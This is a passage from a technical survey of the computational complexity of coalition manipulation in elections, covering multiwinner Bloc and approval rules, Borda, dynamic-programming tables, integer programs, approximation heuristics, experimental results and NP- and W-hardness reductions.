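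The coalition must also place all its approvals, since every ballot contains exactly ℓ of them and a surplus can elect the wrong candidate. Chosen candidates and those certain to win or lose can each take up to t approvals. A candidate who needs w approvals but is not chosen can take only w − 1. Choosing that candidate therefore makes room for t − w + 1 more approvals, so there is more room when the chosen candidates need fewer. Fitting all the approvals thus puts a second upper limit on the total need, and the same table can enforce both limits by using the smaller one.

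When there are more approvals than the chosen candidates can take, Bredereck and colleagues instead pick the most valuable candidates and distribute the remaining approvals afterwards, which can fail. Suppose two manipulators approve three of four candidates each, two candidates win, and ties go against the coalition. The outside scores are 2 for u, v and x and 3 for y, and the values are 10 for u, 3 for v, 2 for y and 0 for x. The coalition does best by withholding one approval from v and one from x, which elects u and y with value 12. For the guess z = 4 with u as the weakest member, their method picks v as the second member. But u and v can't win together, because even if both manipulators leave out y, u, v and x tie at 4 and the rule elects v and x. The smaller limit is 1 here, so the knapsack picks y, which needs one approval. The correction leaves the running time unchanged.

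### Why the running time is polynomial

Knapsack is NP-hard in general because its weights may be very large. Here each weight counts approvals and is at most t, so the total is at most kt. A table with up to m candidates, k seats and kt approvals has O(k²mt) entries. The utilities may have hundreds of digits, because the table stores them but does not index by them.

Bredereck and colleagues give a total time of O(k²m²(n + t)). This appears to leave out a factor of t, since they count O(k²mt) steps per guess and up to m(n + t) guesses, for a total of O(k²m²t(n + t)). The bound does not need to depend on n, the number of outside voters. A candidate's final score exceeds its outside score by at most t, so each possible ĉ allows only t + 1 values of z. That leaves m(t + 1) guesses and a time of O(k²m²t²) once the outside approvals have been counted.

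Bloc, where ℓ = k, has a faster method because every manipulator can approve the committee that the coalition wants. If a manipulator approves somebody outside it, she has left out one of its members, and swapping the two can only help the committee. With identical votes, each supported candidate gains exactly t approvals. The algorithm ranks the candidates by outside score and guesses the strongest one who will miss out. Everyone ranked above that candidate keeps a seat, and the remaining seats go to the most valuable candidates who can overtake the guessed one with t extra approvals. The algorithm takes O(m(m + t + n)) steps.

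### The egalitarian case: a table of utilities

For the egalitarian value, every manipulator must reach q, so a single number no longer describes a partial committee, which may be good for one manipulator and useless to another. The state must record the value each manipulator has so far, much as a table of points records each rival's total.

In the simplest case, all candidates are tied and the tie-breaking rule favours the coalition, so any k candidates can form the committee. Let R(i, j, x₁, …, x_t) be true if some j of the first i candidates give the manipulators utilities x₁, …, x_t, where any utility above q counts as q. This cap is safe because utilities are never negative, so a manipulator who reaches q stays satisfied. The algorithm starts with the empty committee and considers the candidates one at a time. For every true entry, it tries both leaving the candidate out and adding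 the candidate's utilities, capping the totals at q. The coalition succeeds exactly when R(m, k, q, …, q) is true, where m is the number of candidates.

The table has (m + 1)(k + 1)(q + 1)^t entries, and each leads to two others. The factor k + 1 disappears if the algorithm stores the minimum number of candidates needed to reach each vector of utilities, because any remaining candidates can fill the spare seats without doing harm. This table directly extends the knapsack table from one total to t totals and does not appear in the paper by Bredereck and colleagues.

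With q = 1, each manipulator is either satisfied or not, so the vector becomes a set of satisfied manipulators. Suppose that two candidates win, and that candidate a satisfies manipulators 1 and 2, b satisfies 2 and 3, c satisfies only 3, and d satisfies only 1.

| Candidates considered | Satisfied by one candidate | Satisfied by two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| a | {1,2} | none |
| a, b | {1,2}, {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
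| a, b, c | {1,2}, {2,3}, {3} | {1,2,3}, {2,3} |
| a, b, c, d | {1,2}, {2,3}, {3}, {1} | {1,2,3}, {2,3}, {1,2}, {1,3} |

The coalition can satisfy all its members with {a, b}, {a, c} or {b, d}. The table merges these three committees into one entry. This is the usual dynamic program for Set Cover, the problem of choosing k sets that together contain every element. The manipulators are the elements, and each candidate corresponds to the set of manipulators it satisfies.

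In an actual election, candidates also need different numbers of approvals. When ties follow a fixed order, the algorithm can guess z and ĉ as in the utilitarian case and store in each entry the fewest approvals that produce these utilities. The minimum is enough because both conditions on the approvals are upper limits on the total number needed. If ties favour the coalition, guessing z alone is enough because committee members must reach z and no other candidate may exceed it. If ties go against the coalition, the worst outcome can differ between manipulators, so the state would have to record more.

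### Few seats do not make the problem easy

The correspondence with Set Cover also proves hardness. Bredereck and colleagues turn each set into a pending candidate and each element into a manipulator, who gives utility 1 to the candidates whose sets contain her and 0 to the others. A committee of size k gives every manipulator a utility of at least 1 exactly when the k corresponding sets cover all the elements. Set Cover is W[2]-hard for the number of sets chosen, so the egalitarian problem is W[2]-hard for k, even when q = 1 and all utilities are 0 or 1.

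This is consistent with the table's size of about m·k·2^t at q = 1, because the reduction creates a manipulator for every element and so t is unbounded. For a fixed k, the coalition can try all sets of k candidates in about m^k steps, but the hardness result makes an algorithm that is FPT in k unlikely.

Bredereck and colleagues extend the hardness result from choosing among tied candidates to ℓ-Bloc with any tie-breaking rule. They build an election in which ties never matter. Every pending candidate gets t + 2 outside approvals, every confirmed candidate gets at least 2t + 3, and every dummy candidate gets at most 1. One approval from a manipulator lifts a pending candidate above those that receive none, but even t approvals cannot lift it past a confirmed candidate, and no dummy can win. The manipulators can therefore elect any selection of pending candidates and give their remaining approvals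 to dummies. If they have too few approvals to do this, the construction adds at most k manipulators who give utility q to every candidate.

### Few seats and few manipulators together

The problem also remains hard for small coalitions. Bredereck and colleagues prove it W[1]-hard for t + k, using a version of Clique in which each vertex has one of h colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour.

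Suppose there are h colours, each with y vertices numbered from 1 to y. There is one candidate for each vertex, one for each edge between different colours, and one confirmed candidate. The committee has h + h(h − 1)/2 + 1 seats, enough for one vertex per colour, one edge per pair of colours and the confirmed candidate. The threshold is q = y + 1.

For each colour, one manipulator gives y to the confirmed candidate and 1 to each vertex of that colour, so she reaches q only if the committee includes such a vertex. A similar manipulator for each pair of colours ensures that the committee includes an edge between those colours. The committee has exactly enough seats for one candidate per manipulator of these two kinds.

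The remaining manipulators check that the chosen edges fit the chosen vertices. For each ordered pair of colours, two manipulators compare the vertex chosen for the first colour with the endpoint of that colour on the edge chosen for the pair. If the vertex has number α and the endpoint has number β, the first manipulator receives α + (q − β) and the second receives (q − α) + β. Both reach q only if α = β. For example, with q = 101, vertex 40 and endpoint 42, they receive 99 and 103, so the first is dissatisfied.

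The construction uses h + 5h(h − 1)/2 manipulators, a number that depends only on h. For a clique of three colours there are 18 manipulators and seven seats, however large the graph is. But q grows with the graph, because the utilities must be large enough to encode any vertex number. With 100 vertices of each colour, the factor (q + 1)^t in the table is 102^18. For a fixed h this factor is polynomial in the size of the graph, but its exponent grows with h. An algorithm that moved t out of the exponent of q and still handled utilities no larger than the input would imply FPT = W[1].

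The table gives an FPT algorithm for the combined parameter t + q. This parameter accounts for the obstacles in both hardness proofs, since the Set Cover proof requires many manipulators and the Clique proof requires a large threshold.

### Two manipulators and large utilities

The problem is NP-hard even with two manipulators if the utilities are written in binary and so can be very large. A short proof reduces from Partition. (Bredereck and colleagues do not state it separately.) Take r positive integers with sum 2S, let B be the largest, and add r zeros. Each of the 2r numbers becomes a pending candidate, and a candidate with number v gives utility v to the first manipulator and B − v to the second. A confirmed candidate gives the first manipulator rB − 2S and the second nothing. The committee has r + 1 seats, and q = rB − S.

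If the r chosen numbers sum to Y, the first manipulator receives Y + rB − 2S and the second receives rB − Y. The first reaches q exactly when Y is at least S, and the second exactly when Y is at most S. Both can succeed only if Y = S, so some of the integers must add up to S, with zeros filling the other seats.

For the integers 3, 5, 6 and 8, S is 11, B is 8 and q is 21. The confirmed candidate gives the first manipulator 10. The coalition can choose the candidates for 3, 8 and two zeros, which gives the first manipulator 10 + 3 + 8 = 21 and the second 5 + 0 + 8 + 8 = 21.

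The hardness result applies directly when ties favour the coalition. With a fixed tie-breaking order, the same construction works if ballots are long enough, since the two manipulators need at least r approvals between them. If ℓ is a constant, two manipulators have only polynomially many ways to vote and can try them all. For two manipulators, the table has about m·k·(q + 1)² entries, so its size is pseudo-polynomial, like that of a subset-sum table.

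### An integer program for few distinct utilities

Large utilities are less of a problem when only a few different values occur. Bredereck and colleagues group the candidates by type, which is the list of utilities that the t manipulators give them. With u distinct values there are at most u^t types, and candidates of the same type are interchangeable. Let T be a type with |T| pending candidates, let x_T be the number elected from it, and let T[i] be the utility it gives manipulator i. If every candidate is pending, the integer program maximises a number s subject to these constraints:

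- 0 ≤ x_T ≤ |T| for every type T;
- the sum of all x_T is k;
- for every manipulator i, the sum of x_T·T[i] over all types is at least s.

The coalition succeeds if the maximum is at least q. The integer program has at most u^t + 1 variables, and Hendrik Lenstra showed in 1983 that integer programs are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of variables. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in t + u.

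To solve the full manipulation problem, Bredereck and colleagues also sort candidates by how many approvals they lack. When ties favour or oppose the coalition, they guess the lowest winning score, the number of candidates whom the coalition lifts above it, and the number who end up with exactly that score. This gives at most (n + t)m² integer programs, each with O(t·u^t) variables. With a fixed tie-breaking order, each program needs only a guess of z and ĉ.

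The two hardness proofs are consistent with this result. The Set Cover proof has two utility values but many manipulators, and the Clique proof has few manipulators but about y + 1 distinct values. FPT for t + q also follows from the integer program, because utilities above q can be lowered to q, which leaves at most q + 1 values. The table is usually the better choice there. With q = 1 and ten manipulators, it has 1,024 vectors, while the program may have more than a thousand variables, and Lenstra's method takes time exponential in the number of variables. With utilities of 0, 1 and 10^18, the program is still small, but the table is far too large to use.

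Bredereck and colleagues summarise the complexity of ℓ-Bloc in a table. The version below corrects the first bound and adds the two results for t and t + q.

| Evaluation | Parameter or restriction | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian or candidate-wise | none | O(k²m²t(n + t)) |
| Utilitarian or candidate-wise | ℓ = k, or identical votes | O(m(m + t + n)) |
| Egalitarian | none | NP-hard |
| Egalitarian | k, with q = 1 and 0/1 utilities | W[2]-hard |
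| Egalitarian | t + k | W[1]-hard |
| Egalitarian | t + number of distinct utilities | FPT |
| Egalitarian, ties by fixed order or in the coalition's favour | t + q | FPT, by the table |
| Egalitarian, ties in the coalition's favour | t = 2, utilities in binary | NP-hard |

Only the egalitarian variants of coalition manipulation that Bredereck and colleagues studied are hard, although the survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes all the variants as hard. Breaking ties against an egalitarian coalition is also easy. The algorithm takes each manipulator in turn, fills the remaining seats with the pending candidates she likes least, and keeps the lowest total it finds, in O(t·m·log m) time. Finding votes for the coalition to cast remains NP-hard even with this tie-breaking.

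### Ballots with any number of approvals

Under approval voting (AV), voters may approve as many candidates as they like. *Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Yang, 2023) studies coalitions of manipulators under this and related rules. Each manipulator has a set of candidates she honestly approves, rather than numerical utilities. The coalition wants to change its votes so that every new winning committee contains more of each manipulator's approved candidates than the current one does. In a stricter version, every new winning committee must also keep every member of the current committee whom a manipulator honestly approves.

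Both versions are NP-hard for AV, even with four outside voters. Yang reduces from Vertex Cover on graphs where every vertex has three edges. Each edge is a manipulator who approves its two endpoints, so every vertex has three approvals. The outside voters all approve the same κ other candidates, who win the κ seats with four approvals each. No manipulator approves anyone on this committee, so each needs at least one approved candidate on the new one. If the graph has a vertex cover of size κ, all manipulators can approve exactly those vertices and elect them. If not, every committee leaves at least one manipulator without an approved member. The task is again to satisfy every manipulator at least once, with t as large as the number of edges.

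Yang gives an algorithm for AV that runs in polynomial time when the number of manipulators t is constant, so it is an XP algorithm for t. If the coalition can succeed, it can do so with identical ballots. The candidates fall into at most 2^t groups according to which manipulators honestly approve them, and the algorithm guesses how many candidates to support from each group. With m candidates, there are at most (m + 1)^(2^t) combinations, and the algorithm must also choose which members of each group to support.

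If a fixed order breaks ties, the methods for egalitarian committees give better running-time bounds. The coalition can approve exactly the committee it wants, and guessing the weakest member determines which candidates must, may and cannot join. A table can then record how many approved members each manipulator has, up to the number she needs. Since that number is at most k, there are at most (k + 1)^t vectors, so the exponent is t instead of 2^t. The integer program with one variable per group makes the problem FPT for t, since honest approvals amount to utilities of 0 and 1.

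Yang also proves NP-hardness for satisfaction approval voting, where each voter divides one point equally among the candidates she approves, and for minimax approval voting, which minimises the largest distance between the committee and any ballot. For satisfaction approval voting, Yang lists an XP algorithm for t and an FPT algorithm for m. Manipulation under minimax approval voting is also FPT for m, but Yang leaves open its complexity for small t, along with that of proportional approval voting and the Chamberlin–Courant rule. Under these three rules, a candidate's approvals alone do not determine whether it wins, and even finding a winning committee is NP-hard.

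## Integer programming and approximation as alternatives to tables

A table of counts grows with the coalition because it needs an entry for every way of filling the positions. An integer program treats the counts as unknown whole numbers that must satisfy a few linear equations and inequalities. The size of the coalition appears only as a number in those constraints, so manipulation with unweighted votes is FPT in the number of candidates alone.

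### One unknown for every possible vote

*A Unifying Framework for Manipulation Problems* (Knop, Koutecký and Mnich, 2018) identifies two facts behind most results of this kind. With |C| candidates there are only |C|! different rankings, however many people vote, so the number of voters who chose each ranking describes the election. Under many voting rules, candidate p wins exactly when these numbers satisfy a few linear inequalities.

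For a coalition that ranks p first, the program has one unknown for each of the m! orders of the rivals, namely the number of manipulators who cast that vote. The unknowns must add up to t, and each rival's points must stay within its capacity. In the four-vote election, where two manipulators face capacities of 1 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c, let x₁ to x₆ count the votes p>a>b>c, p>a>c>b, p>b>a>c, p>b>c>a, p>c>a>b and p>c>b>a. The constraints are

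- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ = 2,
- 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₅ ≤ 1 for a,
- x₁ + 2x₃ + 2x₄ + x₆ ≤ 2 for b,
- x₂ + x₄ + 2x₅ + 2x₆ ≤ 4 for c.

The three solutions are x₅ = x₆ = 1; x₆ = 2; and x₄ = x₅ = 1. They correspond to the same three pairs of votes as before. With a million manipulators, the program would still have six unknowns, but the numbers on the right-hand side would be larger.

Lenstra's algorithm solves an integer program in time exponential only in the number of unknowns. The program for m rivals has m! unknowns, so five rivals give 120. The running time is therefore O*(m!^O(m!)), which is double-exponential in m.

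### From m! unknowns to m²

Yang and Guo use the m² entries of the matrix of counts as unknowns instead. Every such matrix can be split into complete votes, so the smaller program has a solution exactly when the larger one does.

Yang and Guo then apply a bound by Ravi Kannan, who improved Lenstra's algorithm to O*(ζ^(4.5ζ)) for ζ unknowns. With ζ = m² this is

(m²)^(4.5m²) = m^(9m²) = 2^(9m² log m).

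The last row and column of the matrix follow from the others, so (m − 1)² unknowns are enough:

| Rivals m | One unknown per vote | One per matrix entry | Without the last row and column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 25 | 16 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 100 | 81 |

The program has one matrix for each of the d distinct weights, which gives d·m² unknowns. Weighted manipulation is therefore fixed-parameter tractable when parameterized by m and d together.

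In 2023 Victor Reis and Thomas Rothvoss improved on Kannan's bound with an algorithm that takes time (log ζ)^O(ζ), up to polynomial factors. This reduces the exponent from m² log m to the order of m² log log m.

### Comparison with the table of counts

Filling the count table takes about m·(t + 1)^m steps. The exponent is much smaller than the integer program's, but the base, t + 1, grows with the coalition. The next table shows how large a coalition must be before (t + 1)^m exceeds Kannan's bound, ignoring polynomial factors.

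| Rivals m | Bound with m² unknowns | Coalition size, m² unknowns | Coalition size, (m − 1)² unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4 · 10^38 | 7.6 · 10^12 | 4,100 |
| 4 | 5.0 · 10^86 | 4.7 · 10^21 | 4.6 · 10^9 |
| 5 | 1.9 · 10^157 | 2.8 · 10^31 | 2.2 · 10^17 |

By these bounds, when there are five or more rivals, the count table is the better choice for every coalition that could exist. The integer program is better only when there are very few rivals and thousands of manipulators, or when t is so large that the input encodes it in binary.

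The bounds are a poor guide to actual running times, though. The count table does have up to (t + 1)^m entries, but 10^157 is only an upper bound on the integer program's running time. A practical solver relaxes the whole-number requirement, rules out large groups of assignments at once and often stops early, so on a given election it may finish faster than filling the table would.

### A table whose width does not depend on the coalition

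The program with one unknown per possible vote has m! unknowns but only m + 1 constraints. In 2018 Friedrich Eisenbrand and Robert Weismantel showed that integer programs with few constraints and small coefficients can be solved quickly even with many unknowns. Their method is a dynamic program over running totals, much like the table of points, and it uses a lemma that Ernst Steinitz published in 1913 to limit how many totals it must track.

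Suppose some vectors with d coordinates add up to zero, and no coordinate is larger than L in absolute value. By the lemma, the vectors can be ordered so that no coordinate of any running total exceeds d·L in absolute value.

To apply the lemma to Borda, we first lower every capacity above t(m − 1) to t(m − 1). If the coalition can succeed, we split each rival's unused capacity into t whole numbers from 0 to m − 1 and add these to the rival's points on the t ballots. Each ballot now gives each rival between 0 and 2(m − 1) points, and the totals equal the capacities exactly. Subtracting the average g(c)/t from every entry leaves vectors that sum to zero, with every coordinate at most 2(m − 1) in absolute value. By the lemma, the ballots can be ordered so that after the first i, the padded total of each rival c is within 2m(m − 1) of i·g(c)/t.

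Manipulators of equal weight are interchangeable, so the algorithm can assume an order that keeps the running totals close to the straight line from zero to the capacities. It then needs only the totals in a corridor around that line. With m rivals, the corridor contains at most (4m(m − 1) + 1)^m vectors for each prefix of manipulators, regardless of the size of the coalition. For three rivals, this bound is 15,625. The number of choices per vector also depends only on m, so the total time for t manipulators is t·m^O(m).

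A table alone therefore solves unweighted Borda manipulation in FPT time parameterized by the number of rivals, with an exponent of order m log m instead of m² log m. The corridor has fewer entries than the count table once there are about 120 manipulators for three rivals, or about 240 for five. Klaus Jansen and Lars Rohwedder later refined the general method so that its running time depends only on the logarithm of numbers such as t.

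Betzler and colleagues wanted an algorithm for few candidates that avoids integer programming, and Bredereck and colleagues asked, in a list of challenges for the field, whether direct combinatorial algorithms could replace Lenstra's method. The corridor meets both requests for unweighted Borda. It does not quite settle Yang's question about single-exponential time, because its m^O(m) running time grows faster than 2^O(m).

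### n-fold integer programs

Grouping voters by ranking works only if voters in the same group are interchangeable. In bribery problems they may not be, because two voters with the same ranking can charge different prices. *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time*, by Knop, Koutecký and Mnich, therefore gives each voter separate variables and relies on the structure of the integer program rather than its size.

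An n-fold integer program consists of n blocks of unknowns, called bricks. Local constraints involve one brick at a time, and a few global constraints link all the bricks. The coefficients must be the same in every brick, while the right-hand sides of the local constraints may differ. The algorithm, by Raymond Hemmecke, Shmuel Onn and Lyubov Romanchuk, starts from a feasible solution and improves it step by step. If any improvement exists, one exists that is simple enough for a dynamic program to find by going through the bricks. With b unknowns, s local constraints per brick, r global constraints and largest coefficient Δ, the running time is

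Δ^(O(brs + b²s))·n³,

times the number of digits in the input. The number of bricks appears only in the polynomial factor.

Knop and colleagues use one brick per voter. Its main unknowns are the candidates' positions in the voter's final vote, and the local constraints make these positions distinct and compute the points and the cost. The global constraints compare p's total with each rival's. After they linearize the conditions, b, s, r and Δ are all of order |C|², where |C| = m + 1 is the number of candidates, so the exponent is of order |C|^6.

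The problem they solve is called Multi-Bribery. A briber pays voters to swap neighbouring candidates, to approve more or fewer candidates, or to join or leave the election, and wants to make p win at the lowest cost. Each voter may also charge a fixed fee for being influenced at all. Coalition manipulation is the special case in which this fee is 0 for the manipulators and infinite for everyone else, and all other changes are free or forbidden. For scoring rules that give at most |C| points per vote, including Borda, the time is

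2^(O(|C|^6 log |C|))·n³.

Knop and colleagues compare this with the older double-exponential bound for Borda manipulation, which it improves on greatly. However, Yang and Guo had already obtained a smaller exponent, 9m² log m, in 2013. The n-fold method is valuable mainly because it handles individual prices and many other voting rules. For the coalition problem itself, its theoretical running time is worse than that of the matrix program, the corridor and, for any realistic coalition, the count table.

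Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2017), in *Combinatorial n-fold Integer Programming and Applications*, use a special form of n-fold program in which the only local constraint fixes the sum of the unknowns in a brick. For scoring rules, they solve swap bribery, where the briber pays only for swaps, in time |C|^(O(|C|²))·T³ times a logarithmic factor, with T the number of voter types. Coalition manipulation is the case of swap bribery in which the manipulators' swaps cost nothing, every other swap costs 1, and the budget is 0. It has at most |C|! + 1 voter types, so the exponent is of order |C|² log |C|, as in Yang and Guo's program.

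Large weights remain a problem for all of these programs because a voter's weight multiplies her points in the global constraints. As a result, either the bricks no longer all share the same coefficients, or the coefficients become large.

### Divisible votes

Unweighted Borda manipulation is hard because ballots are indivisible. *Continuous Computational Social Choice* (Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual voters with a continuous mass, and a briber can move any fraction of it to a new ranking. If each type of voter charges a flat price for any change, bribery then takes polynomial time under every scoring rule, whereas with whole voters it is NP-hard for many of them. This result covers manipulation by a coalition, since its members can be assigned a price of zero and everyone else a price above the budget. It does not apply to whole ballots, so the bounds above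 still hold. Even with divisible voters, Borda bribery remains NP-hard when each pair of candidates has its own swap price.

The inequality test by Betzler and colleagues is exact for a Borda coalition with divisible ballots, so no linear program is needed. The test compares the smallest capacities with the points that the rivals who have them must take. Richard Rado proved in 1952 that its conditions describe exactly the point totals that mixtures of rankings can produce. The single manipulator who faced capacities of 1, 2, 2 and 2 passed the test but had no successful vote. If she could split her ballot, she could stay within those capacities by giving the rivals 1, 5/3, 5/3 and 5/3.

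In *A Scheduling Approach to Coalitional Manipulation*, Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia (2010) first solve the problem with divisible ballots, then round the result. They treat each rival as a job and each position as a machine. A job's length is the number of points by which p trails the rival, and a machine's speed is the number of points p gains on the rival in that position. Time corresponds to the number of manipulators. A job may switch machines at any moment but cannot run on two at once, just as a rival cannot take two positions in one ballot.

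In the four-vote election, p has 4 points and the rivals have 8, 7 and 5. To win outright, p must gain 5, 4 and 2 points on them, and the machines have speeds 3, 2 and 1. The length of the shortest schedule is the largest of 5/3, (5 + 4)/(3 + 2) and (5 + 4 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 1), which is 11/6. So one manipulator is too few, but two are enough.

A schedule consists of periods during which no job changes machines. Each period corresponds to one ranking, cast by a number of manipulators that may be fractional. Xia and colleagues round these numbers carefully to find a successful coalition with at most m − 1 more members than necessary. The guarantee holds for every scoring rule with unweighted votes.

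### One extra manipulator for Borda

For Borda, a simpler greedy method gives a closer approximation. In *Algorithms for the coalitional manipulation problem*, Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2009) let the manipulators vote one after another. Each ranks p first, then the rivals from lowest to highest current score. If the given coalition can succeed, this method succeeds with one additional manipulator whose weight equals the largest weight in the coalition.

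One example shows that the extra vote can be necessary. Three of the five outside voters vote 6>5>4>3>2>p>1, and the other two vote 2>3>4>5>6>p>1. Four manipulators raise p's score from 5 points to 29.

| Rival | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside score | 0 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Capacity with t = 4 | 28 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Points from the greedy method | 20 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
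| Final score, greedy | 20 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Points from a successful coalition | 20 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Final score, successful coalition | 20 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

With four manipulators, the five strong rivals must receive at least 4·(0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 40 points. Their capacities add up to exactly 40, so each rival must be filled exactly to capacity. The greedy method spreads the points evenly. Its first ballot makes all five scores equal, its second makes them unequal, and the next two repeat the pattern, which leaves at least one rival over capacity. A fifth manipulator makes the scores equal again, at 30 points against 35 for p. The count table needs at most 5^6 = 15,625 vectors to find the solution with four.

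The proof of the guarantee uses a group G of strong rivals. G starts with the rivals that have the highest outside score, then repeatedly adds every rival that the method ever ranks below a member of G. The members of G therefore always take the last |G| places, so no other ballots could give them fewer points in total. If p does not finish above the average score of G, no coalition with these weights can succeed.

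Next, Zuckerman and colleagues prove that when the final scores in G are sorted, neighbouring scores differ by at most w_max, the largest weight. The highest score therefore exceeds the average by at most w_max·(m − 1)/2. An additional manipulator of weight w_max raises the average by at most w_max·(m − 1)/2. These two amounts total at most w_max·(m − 1), while p gains w_max·m, so p overtakes even the strongest rival.

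The argument requires only that p finish above the average of G, which the inequality test guarantees. So if t manipulators of equal weight pass the test, t + 1 can always win. If t is the smallest number that passes, the smallest successful coalition therefore has either t or t + 1 members. Deciding between these two numbers is the NP-hard part of unweighted Borda manipulation.

Rounding the weights and filling a table of points needs only a small extra vote, but it runs in polynomial time only when the number of candidates is fixed. The greedy method needs a full extra vote but works for any number of candidates and any weights. Under unweighted veto, it finds the smallest possible coalition.

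### Approximating the margin

Because a coalition cannot always recruit more voters, Keller and colleagues keep the coalition fixed and minimise the margin by which the strongest candidate beats p. Their linear program has a variable for each pair of a rival and a complete list of the scores that rival might receive. There are exponentially many lists, but the ellipsoid method can solve the program without writing them all out, given a fast procedure for finding violated constraints of the dual program. The algorithm then rounds the fractional solution to actual votes, which adds an error to the margin.

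For unweighted Borda, randomised rounding draws one list of scores at random for each rival. Every rival stays within its limit, but the lists together may use some scores too often. By a rough calculation, repairing this adds about t·√(m log m) points to a rival's total. The greedy method keeps the strongest rival within (m − 1)/2 points of the best possible result, so randomised rounding has the better guarantee only when there are few manipulators and many rivals. With a hundred rivals and a constant factor of 1, it is better for at most two manipulators.

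Both methods can leave p a few points short in an election that the coalition could win. An exact table or integer program is needed whenever the decision depends on those points.

### What the experiments found

Zuckerman and colleagues argue informally that such cases should be rare, because if the manipulators' total weight varies widely, it will seldom fall into the narrow window where the coalition is just large enough but the greedy method still fails. This is plausible if the coalition's size is a matter of chance, but a coalition that recruits as few people as it can always ends up at the edge of that window.

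Davies and colleagues tested this edge by looking for the smallest successful coalition in each election. The elections had 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 candidates, and the number of voters outside the coalition took the same values. In half of the experiments every ranking was equally likely. In the other half they drew votes from an urn that at first held each ranking once. After each draw they returned the vote and added as many copies of it as there are possible rankings, so the second voter agreed with the first about half the time.

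They compared the greedy method with two of their own score-distributing heuristics. Largest Fit gives the largest remaining score to the rival with the most remaining capacity. Average Fit also takes into account how many scores each rival still has to receive. An exact search with a time limit of one hour supplied the true minimum for 32,502 of 32,679 distinct elections with equally likely rankings. These are the shares of the solved elections in which each method found a smallest coalition:

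| Candidates | Elections solved | Greedy | Largest Fit | Average Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,771 | 94% | 93% | 100% |
| 8 | 5,893 | 86% | 88% | 99% |
| 16 | 5,966 | 77% | 82% | 99% |
| 32 | 5,968 | 71% | 81% | 99% |
| 64 | 5,962 | 67% | 80% | 98% |
| 128 | 5,942 | 66% | 80% | 98% |
| All | 32,502 | 75% | 83% | 99% |

In the urn elections, the exact search succeeded in all but one of 31,530 cases. Average Fit found the minimum in more than 99% of them, the greedy method in 76%, and Largest Fit in only 42%. A heuristic that does well on independent votes can thus do badly when voters resemble one another.

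The guarantee implies that whenever the greedy method failed, it used exactly one manipulator too many. The percentages leave out the 177 elections with equally likely rankings that the exact search could not solve within an hour, and these may well include the hardest ones.

### Random elections and worst-case tables

Random elections rarely look like the tight elections in the hardness proofs, where the rivals have no spare capacity, like the five strong rivals in the example by Zuckerman and colleagues. Adding one voter to the coalition raises every rival's capacity by m, so the capacities of the j strongest rivals rise by j·m in total, while these rivals need to take only j(j − 1)/2 more points. With 127 rivals and j = 5, the spare capacity grows by 635 − 10 = 625 points. If the spare capacity of the smallest successful coalition falls at random within this range, it will seldom be zero,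 and a good heuristic will have plenty to work with.

The experiments therefore support a claim about typical elections under two ways of drawing votes, but not about the worst-case size of a table. The exact results also did not come from the tables described here. With 127 rivals and two manipulators, a count table can have about 4·10^60 vectors.

The results suggest that a table is worth filling only when the inequality test passes but the heuristics find no suitable votes. If the test fails, the coalition cannot succeed, and if a heuristic finds suitable votes, it can. In the remaining cases the coalition needs an exact method, and a table works as long as there are few rivals.

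## How far the parameters can be reduced: hardness results and lower bounds

Under unweighted Borda, keeping the coalition small does not make manipulation easy when there are many candidates. The greedy algorithm handles a single manipulator, but the problem is already NP-hard with two.

### Why two manipulators are enough

Both hardness proofs from 2011 start from a problem that Davies and colleagues call Permutation Sum. Given n integers X₁, …, Xₙ that add up to n(n + 1), the problem is to decide whether there are two permutations σ and π of 1, …, n with σ(i) + π(i) = Xᵢ for every i. Wenci Yu, Han Hoogeveen and Jan Karel Lenstra proved in 2004 that this is NP-complete. No Xᵢ can exceed 2n in a solvable instance, so the problem is hard even when all the numbers are small.

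Two coalition votes are also two permutations of the points 0, …, m − 1. In a tight election, where the capacities add up to exactly m(m − 1), every rival must get exactly its capacity. Suppose six rivals have capacities 3, 3, 3, 7, 7 and 7. These add up to 30, as required, and pass the inequality test by Betzler and colleagues, yet the coalition cannot succeed. The rival who gets 0 points from the first vote must get 3 from the second, because one vote cannot give it 7. The rival who gets 4 points from the first vote must also get 3 from the second, to reach 7, but only one rival can get 3 points from the second vote.

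Davies and colleagues turn any instance of Permutation Sum into an election with n + 3 candidates, in which a tie counts as a success. Two manipulators raise p's score by 2(n + 2), since p has n + 2 rivals.

| Candidate | Score before the coalition votes | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| p | C | |
| Rival i, for i = 1, …, n | C + 2(n + 2) − Xᵢ | Xᵢ |
| Bottom rival | C + 2(n + 2) | 0 |
| Top rival | at most C | at least 2(n + 2) |

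Both manipulators must rank the bottom rival last. The n numbered rivals then receive at least 1 + 2 + … + n points from each vote, or at least n(n + 1) in total. Their capacities sum to n(n + 1), so they must take the positions worth 1 to n in both votes, and rival i must get exactly Xᵢ points. The top rival gets n + 1 points from each vote. The manipulators can therefore succeed if and only if the two permutations exist.

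Betzler and colleagues need only three outside votes to produce the intended capacities. They put p in position 3m/4 in all three votes and choose each important rival's positions so that they add up to m/4 + G, where G is its intended capacity. The rival starts 2m − G points ahead of p, and two manipulators raise p by 2m, which leaves the rival a capacity of G. Rivals with the same capacity cannot share a position, so the construction spreads them out and fills the gaps with dummy candidates. If there are k important rivals and at most z of them share a capacity, the construction adds 8zk dummies.

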